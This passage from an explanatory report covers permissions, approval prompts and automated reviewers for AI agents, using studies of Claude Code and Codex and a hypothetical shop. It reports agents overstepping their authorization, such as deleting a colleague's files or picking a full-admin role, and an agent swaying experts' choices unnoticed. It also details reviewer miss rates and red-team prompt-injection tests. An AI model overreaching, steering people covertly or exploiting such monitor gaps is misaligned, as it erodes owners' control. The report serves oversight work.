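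Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask," so they still faced most of the overreach as approval prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the day began, participants had said that the assistant should never take certain actions. They later received prompts about such actions in 56 cases and approved 24 of them.

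The approval rate is higher partly because people who chose "never" saw no prompts, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Even if the four who saw no prompt would all have refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those asked about every action. The overall blocking rate isn't affected because it includes everyone.

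Yan couldn't determine why people with rules approved more. The rules may have made them feel that they had already taken care of safety, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an owner's sense of control isn't good evidence that the permissions work.

The experiment has other limits. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the four categories were coarse, so a rule against spending money would have blocked both the lounge pass and the taxi to the airport. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the random assignment, although the result was similar without them. In the automatic condition, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so the 53.9% measures people's decisions rather than the model's ability to block overreach.

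Coarse categories don't fully explain why people chose "ask", however. Most people chose it for private data too, even though both private-data actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. They couldn't have known in advance that the agent would need no private data. The shop's owner knows more about the job than they did, and can answer "never" for anything the current stage doesn't need.

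Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would refer to them, and offering narrower rules based on what they approve. For example, an owner who always approves replies to the courier could let the agent email that address without asking, but still require it to ask about new addresses. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

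### Predicting what a user would permit

Software could also predict a user's answers, so the user wouldn't have to write rules. Wu and colleagues tested this for data sharing in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary future assistant by deciding which of their data it should share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Each person's answers were fairly consistent within a context and often resembled other people's.

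The researchers' system uses both patterns. A language model receives examples of the user's earlier decisions, while collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, draws on the choices of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the user, and examples from one to four requests improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but this left other decisions unpredicted.

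At 85.1% accuracy, the predictor would get about 15 of every 100 decisions wrong. That error rate could be acceptable for sharing a shoe size but not for sharing a customer's address with a stranger. Even among its high-confidence predictions, five or six in a hundred would be wrong. Wu and colleagues would place the predictor in the software around the model, where the model can't directly access it. They studied only data sharing, so their results don't show whether software could predict which refunds an owner would approve.

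Accuracy here means agreement with the user, and participants often granted too much access or too little. Yan's participants approved many actions that nobody had asked for, and a predictor trained on those approvals would learn to approve the same actions. The predictor could save an owner time on routine lookups, but it shouldn't be able to override a "never" rule.

### How permissions loosen in use

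People often loosen their permissions while they are busy with something else. Claude Code can ask before it runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule as of June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

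Many of these rules allow almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A user may write the second kind of rule to let the agent run one harmless script, but it also lets the agent run a Python program that deletes files or sends them to another computer. About half of the people who wrote rules wrote broad ones if these percentages are shares of that group, and almost all did if they are shares of all users.

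Other shortcuts are common. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of sessions with a user present started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, which suspends the broadest allow rules so that its automated reviewer can check the commands they cover. The figures are also for programmers, who may be quicker than a shop owner to write a rule and may work in sandboxes, where broad permissions do less harm.

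The products make it easy to loosen permissions. In Claude Code, a prompt about a shell command can include a button that approves the command and switches to auto mode. ChatGPT's approval cards can offer to allow low-risk actions from then on or, in some cases, to always allow an app's actions. An owner who is serving a customer can approve every future email with one click, instead of just the one at hand. To tighten the permission again, the owner has to find the right menu.

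Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* sensibly advises users of its assistant to start by pre-approving the read-only functions they use often, to keep approving deletions and broad changes by hand until they are confident, and to review these choices from time to time. The shop's owner could go further by putting the most important limits where they are harder to change. Changing a daily cap in the payment system takes a separate login, so the owner is less likely to raise it in a hurry.

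### Permissions for the shop's five stages

The table sets permissions for the shop, using the rewritten assignment for stage 5. Limits carry over from one stage to the next unless a later row loosens them. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Allow | Ask | Deny | Limits outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label mail | Read incoming mail; add and change labels | Nothing | Send, forward or delete mail | A login that can only read and label; access ends after four weeks |
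| 2. Draft replies | Look up orders and deliveries; save drafts | Nothing | Send mail; change an order | A read-only login for order records |
| 3. Send routine replies | Reply to customers who have written in | Replies that promise money or mention an injury or a lawyer | Write to anyone else; send attachments | At most 150 emails a day |
| 4. Refund up to $50 | Refund up to $50 per order, to the card that paid | Larger refunds, and any refund beyond the daily cap | Pay anyone else; change bank details | A key that can only issue refunds, with a cap of $500 a day |
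| 5. Resolve customers' problems fairly | Offer 10% off the next order; reword standard replies | Adopt a new policy; use a means not listed here | Change prices, the returns policy or stored records; open accounts; use other agents | $500 a day for refunds and discounts together; $10 a day for computing; the owner renews all access every four weeks |

The first two stages have no "ask" rules because the agent can't send mail and the owner already reads every draft. If the mail service only offers drafting and sending as a single permission, the login alone can't block sending, so the owner will also need a deny rule in the harness.

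Software can enforce some of these entries much better than others. At stage 4, it only has to compare the refund with the order and the cap. At stage 3, it can check that the agent is replying to someone who wrote in and search the draft for "lawyer", but it can't reliably tell whether a message is routine. For example, a customer who writes "my hand is still bleeding" has mentioned an injury without using the word "injury". The owner could have an automated reviewer look for such cases, but that would replace a fixed rule with another model's judgment.

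The gap is widest at stage 5, because no payment system can detect that an agent has adopted a new policy, such as steering every customer who asks about a return towards a discount. The owner can still limit how many customers such a policy affects by capping discount codes at, say, ten a day. The agent would then have to stop and ask after the tenth code, which would give the owner a reason to look at the replies.

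Before each stage begins, the owner should test the limits directly, using the agent's own key. If refunds are limited to $50, the owner should attempt a $60 refund on a test order. If it goes through, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions. Asking the agent for the refund is a poor test, because it may refuse only on account of those instructions.

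## Approving actions by hand or by automated reviewer

Some of the shop's permissions require the agent to ask before it acts. The owner can answer these approval prompts by hand or leave them to an automated reviewer. People stop reading the prompts when there are too many. An automated reviewer keeps checking them however many there are, but it can enforce only the limits it has been given.

### Approval fatigue

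Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts. If the shop's agent asked for approval before sending each of its hundred daily emails, nearly all the emails would be fine. The owner would soon learn that reading the prompts rarely changes the answer, and would start approving emails without reading them.

Software practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An owner who has approved 300 refunds in a row may not have checked them all, so those approvals are weak evidence that the agent is ready for more freedom.

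Many prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). The shop has the same problem if a prompt reads "Refund order 4417?" The owner needs to see the customer's message, the photograph and the relevant line of the returns policy to decide.

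People who carefully review an agent's results may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

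Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes the agent had made to the code also tended to pay closer attention to several kinds of action. These findings rely on volunteers' reports of their own habits.

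Approval rates are a poor measure of fatigue. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and in August Anthropic reported 97%. These high rates don't show that users are careless, because if 99.5% of the proposed actions are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include some prompts that people should refuse.

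### One dangerous command

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people and an automated reviewer would approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

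The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers did worst on the commands that the reviewer missed, where a second check was most needed, and caught about 5% of them.

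Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early in a session.

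Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 prompted actions are dangerous. At the rates in this experiment, about 4.3 of the 5 would get past the testers and 0.55 would get past the reviewer. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, the reviewer would also block about four of the 995 safe actions, nearly as many as the dangerous ones it would catch.

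The result also matters for the earlier rule about when an agent should ask. In the $40 refund example, each question costs 50 cents but would prevent only about 11 cents of losses if the owner were as inattentive as the testers.

There is good reason to expect a shop owner to do better than the testers, because an owner stands to lose real money and the testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than an owner would be in ordinary use. Anthropic also paid for the experiment and published it to justify a change to its own product. And because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% is weak evidence of how well the reviewer handles subtler mistakes.

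Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, yet those who judged every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. Their job was easier in some ways, because the prompts were few and in plain language, and overreach was common enough that caution was often warranted. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

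People can refuse a bad action when they understand its consequences and don't see too many requests. The shop's owner could test their own attention by having someone mix a few deliberately wrong refund requests for test orders in with the real ones. If the owner approves most of the wrong ones, the approval step provides little protection.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent prepares in plan mode but only 3% of prompts about individual actions, according to Anthropic. This suggests asking people about fewer, larger decisions.

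*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things an agent can show for approval, but most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. In the survey of 203 developers, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had interrupted one because it was about to run a risky command. A plan lets the user catch the first two problems before the agent starts work.

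Suppose a courier loses a vanload of the shop's parcels and thirty customers write in. The agent could ask the owner to approve thirty replies one by one, or it could propose refunding everyone's postage and replacing any parcel that hasn't arrived by Friday. The owner is far more likely to think about the single proposal than about each reply, and to notice that the shop has only twelve mugs left to send as replacements.

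The 39% does not measure safety, however, because a user may reject a plan out of preference for a different design, and a longer proposal contains more to object to. Anthropic's experiment tested prompts for single commands, so it provides no evidence on whether people would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan. The agent may also do things that aren't in the plan. One option for approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the steps that follow.

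### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Each action in auto mode goes through these steps, based on Anthropic's current documentation and its March article:

1. The program applies the user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules, with a few exceptions.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, mostly run without review.
3. The program sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the reviewer.
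4. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
5. If the quick check flags the action, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.

Adding the second look blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. In the March test, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both steps together. Anthropic also tested the checks on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could be from about 9% to 30%.

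The reviewer receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out what the tools return, because a web page or file may contain malicious instructions. As a result, the reviewer lacks some facts. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4471, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

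The reviewer also has to work out what the user has authorized. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. Consent is harder to judge when the user has said something close to what the agent is doing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognized the danger but treated a vague remark, such as "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), as permission for a drastic step.

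Users can state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewer will block actions that break them. But the program may lose such a message when it condenses a long conversation. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The March article describes an added instruction not to work around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The user can also approve a blocked action from a list, which lets the agent try it again. When nobody is present to answer, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of the job. An action also doesn't run if the reviewer doesn't return a usable decision.

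Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions clearly call for them. An owner who turns it on to avoid approval prompts may also stop hearing about cases the returns policy doesn't cover, so the "ask if" part of the assignment becomes more important.

### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the feature, describes the process:

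1. The agent works inside the sandbox, where permitted actions run without review.
2. When it needs something outside, such as a blocked website or a file in another folder, it requests approval.
3. A separate agent receives the request with a condensed record of the work. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it usually gets the main agent's visible messages and the results from its tools. It can look things up, but rarely does.
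4. The reviewer weighs what the user wanted against the likely harm and the security policy, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, the main agent has to find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. It may not pursue the same result by another route.

The program interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one denied action for one more attempt, but the request still goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

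*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an automated reviewer reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times, instead of the 720 times that approving each action by hand would have required.

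The illustration shows how much attention Auto-review can save, but not how many of the 713 approved actions it should have refused. The saving also depends on the sandbox, which kept nearly 93% of the actions from needing review. A much larger share of a shop agent's actions would need review, because most of its useful work reaches customers.

OpenAI measured misses on test cases, most of them synthetic, because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The useful figure here is recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses:

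- **Overeager actions**, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations: 90.3%.
- **Malicious instructions** planted in material that the agent reads: 99.3%. This falls to 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.
- **A hard monitoring benchmark**, in which the reviewer had to reject at least one action in a sequence: 96.1%.

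Automated reviewers may catch invented cases more easily than real ones. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. The comparison is rough because the two sets involved different dangers, but it is a reason not to expect 90% recall in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that a reviewer can be misled and checks only the actions sent to it.

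### Limits that nobody stated

Independent researchers got much worse results when the reviewer had to judge whether the user had authorized an action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and a similar agent, Qwen Code, on 128 tasks such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. An answer key defined which jobs or files the agent was allowed to touch. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose, and the reviewer approved the agent's proposal to delete some that belonged to a colleague.

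Overall, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions. The researchers found no statistically reliable sign that the reviewers could tell authorized actions from out-of-scope ones.

The reviewers had little chance of identifying the 143 out-of-scope actions, because 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. The researchers then added one statement of the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from a particular project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

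| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's "before" figure is higher than 13 of 24 because the reviewer didn't always give the same answer. It reviewed the same 24 actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

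Using a more capable reviewing model did not remove the need to state the limits. Codex and Qwen Code did no better with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second check, and the program treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. Stating limits clearly can therefore prevent out-of-scope proposals, which is better than relying on a reviewer to catch them.

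Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. Codex's reviewer sometimes recognized that the user hadn't authorized an action and approved it anyway, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. It approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorized and medium-risk.

These percentages are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing, on a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits unclear. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The improvement is probably a best case, because the added statements came from the answer key and a real user's statements would have gaps.

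The shop's owner can still copy the method. "Clear out old drafts" doesn't tell the agent or the reviewer which drafts to delete, so the agent may delete a half-written letter to the landlord. "Delete only drafts that you wrote and that are more than 30 days old" makes this clear and takes only a few seconds longer to type.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model judged how serious any harm in each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

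That comparison is weaker than it looks. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, so it is not a random sample. People also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks every tool call himself when working on live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the riskiest work and would show more harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the model does.

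Anthropic paid two outside organizations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with malicious instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The reviewer's effect is easier to see in the results for Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although part of that drop may come from the sandbox.

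### When the default changes

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option that users had to turn on. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). By late September, a new version had made it the default on every plan, with some exceptions for organizations that handle health data. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the version as 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

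Users who had already chosen a mode could keep it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The others got a notice, and their new sessions began in auto mode. This gave the agent more autonomy without these users deciding to grant it, and without any evidence of how it handled their own work. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

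Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the old prompts protected people less than they seemed to. Two of its employees told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The change probably does reduce the risk for a programmer who approved everything by reflex, but it is less suitable for someone who read each prompt. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

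The October extension has the weakest support. Anthropic's August figures cover only Claude Code, but people also use the Claude apps for work other than programming. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, refused far more of the unwanted actions than the professional testers did. Manual approval, which is no longer the default in the apps, may therefore be more useful to non-programmers than to programmers.

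People who accepted the old default hadn't chosen a stage either. An owner who has chosen one should set the mode explicitly, even if it matches the current default, because an explicit setting normally stays in place when the default changes. The owner can also keep particular decisions by using ask rules, which still bring up a prompt in auto mode. The agent can then work unsupervised on the shop's records but stop before it writes to a customer. Similarly, one of the managers in Vorwerck's article, at the health company Garner, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

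## How users extend trust with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked people to approve each action unless they changed its settings. Those changes are some of the best evidence of how people choose to delegate more. Anthropic found in a February 2026 study of agent autonomy that users let the agent do more without asking for approval as they gained experience. The reasons are much less clear, though some users had probably learned that the agent was reliable and others may have stopped checking.

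### What Claude Code users did

New users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which Claude never stops to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic interprets as trust building steadily. These figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The shop's owner would make a similar change between stage 2, where they read every draft, and stage 3, where they look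 through the sent mail and stop the agent if a reply seems odd.

However, interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. The study defines expertise as command of the task rather than length of use, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But if new users' turns averaged five actions and experienced users' turns averaged 12, interruptions would fall from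 one per 100 actions to one per 133, even as the rate per turn rose from 5% to 9%.

The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions may have changed, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

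### How risky the delegated work was

The February study also examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). It also scored autonomy, where a low score means that the agent was following explicit instructions and a high one that it was operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions, such as these:

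| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Move reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Release bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watch email and alert staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Few groups of actions scored high on both risk and autonomy. One exception was planting hidden code to steal access keys (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0), though Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. The scores are more useful for comparing actions than as measurements, because Claude assigned them by general judgment and couldn't tell whether a trade or a chemical was real.

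About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The shop's stage 3 therefore consists of a kind of action that was rare in this sample. The sample exaggerates that rarity because it counts tool calls, so a coding job that edits files 200 times counts for far more than an agent that sends one email.

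People were less involved in more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also assign more of the complex tasks. The lower involvement matters because an early mistake in a complex task can affect more later steps.

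### Four explanations for the rise in auto-approval

The rise may reflect justified trust. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, engineers described moving from simple tasks to more complex ones as their trust grew. According to the February study, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the best evidence for the explanation because it covers both people's involvement and the results. But Claude judged the successes, and the people involved work for the company that makes it. The averages also can't show whether the employees who intervened less were the ones whose agents had improved.

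Habit could produce the same curve, because people who tire of approving actions can switch the prompts off without learning anything about the agent. A small experiment in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* suggests that delegation can grow separately from trust. Fifty-six people at an Italian technical university judged an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and chose what they would do with a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully. With each successive question, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22%, even after the researchers adjusted for trust. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2% to 45%), and the researchers can't say whether learning, fatigue or familiarity caused the increase. The session was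 designed to take about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about months of use.

Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people configuring the product to suit themselves. Some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting. They would switch once and stay there, whereas a user whose trust was growing might allow a few commands first and more later. Both patterns produce a smooth curve when averaged over thousands of people, so the curve can't be used to tell them apart.

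The last possibility, which the February study doesn't discuss, is that cautious users left. Suppose that 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 are still there at 750 sessions but only 24 of the 80, auto-approvers make up 16 of the remaining 40 users, or 40%. Departures like these could produce the published rise without any change in anyone's trust.

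People who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anyone who signed up after September 19 had at most 152 days before the study appeared on February 18, so they must have averaged at least about five sessions a day. Novices may be more likely to give up before gaining that much experience. In Anthropic's study of expertise, 19% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% of such sessions among other users. People can abandon a session and still use the product again, but those who keep failing have less reason to return.

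A quarter of sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, but that figure isn't broken down by user experience, so it can't extend the earlier curve. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so a new user's session can now run without routine prompts even if the user has never considered how much to trust the agent. Any comparison of sessions before and after that change would reflect the new default as well as users' own choices.

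### Whether experienced people still supervise

Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. That seems right in principle, but they also have to notice when to intervene.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment caused. Each specialist analyzed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to expand or drop a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

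Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's preference also made people far more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

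Both options were defensible, so the specialists weren't making mistakes when they agreed, and there was little harm in following a well-argued suggestion. The trial therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad analysis, but it does show that people can hand over decisions without noticing. This is a particular problem for open-ended goals, where most choices have no single right answer. If the shop's agent argues politely for offering store credit before refunds, the owner may adopt the policy and remember it as their own idea.

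Time also limits how closely people can supervise agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that staff were working with interactively logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building monitoring tools, so they increasingly supervise through summaries and alerts.

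### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The steady growth suggests that people were gradually making fuller use of what existing models could do.

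The growth could have other causes. People may switch to a new model over several weeks, which would smooth out a jump. Anthropic lists product improvements and more ambitious tasks as possible factors. A longer turn also shows only that the user let the agent continue, and someone may later discard the work from a 45-minute turn.

The comparison with METR's five-hour estimate is even weaker, because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. If an agent spent 15 minutes rewriting 200 product descriptions that would take the shop's owner five hours, METR's method would count a five-hour task, while Anthropic's data would show a 15-minute turn. The gap would look like a large overhang even though the owner had handed over the entire job.

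Turns get shorter when models run faster or agents split work among helpers, so turn length can fall while autonomy rises. METR's tasks also differ from the ones users bring. METR looks for the hardest work an agent can manage in an idealized setting, where nobody interrupts and failure has no consequences. Users bring whatever they need done, and much of it is small, so a median turn of 45 seconds may only reflect how little work most requests need.

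Autonomy also covers several kinds of freedom. In the 400,000 coding sessions that Anthropic studied for its report on expertise, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. So even if a model could safely take more coding steps unasked, that would be little evidence that it could decide what a shop's refund policy should achieve.

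Giving agents more freedom may increase output. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, programmers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But these programmers may have been more productive already, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the changes. A direct test would run the agent on copies of the same jobs with more and less freedom, then compare output, errors and side effects.

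Users' caution might be reasonable even if the overhang is real. If the shop's agent drafts 98 good emails out of 100, it can arguably handle sending them alone, but an owner who reads the drafts still prevents two bad emails a day. Whether that is worth an hour and forty minutes of reading depends on what the bad emails might say, which no measure of the agent's ability includes.

### How people learn to trust a machine

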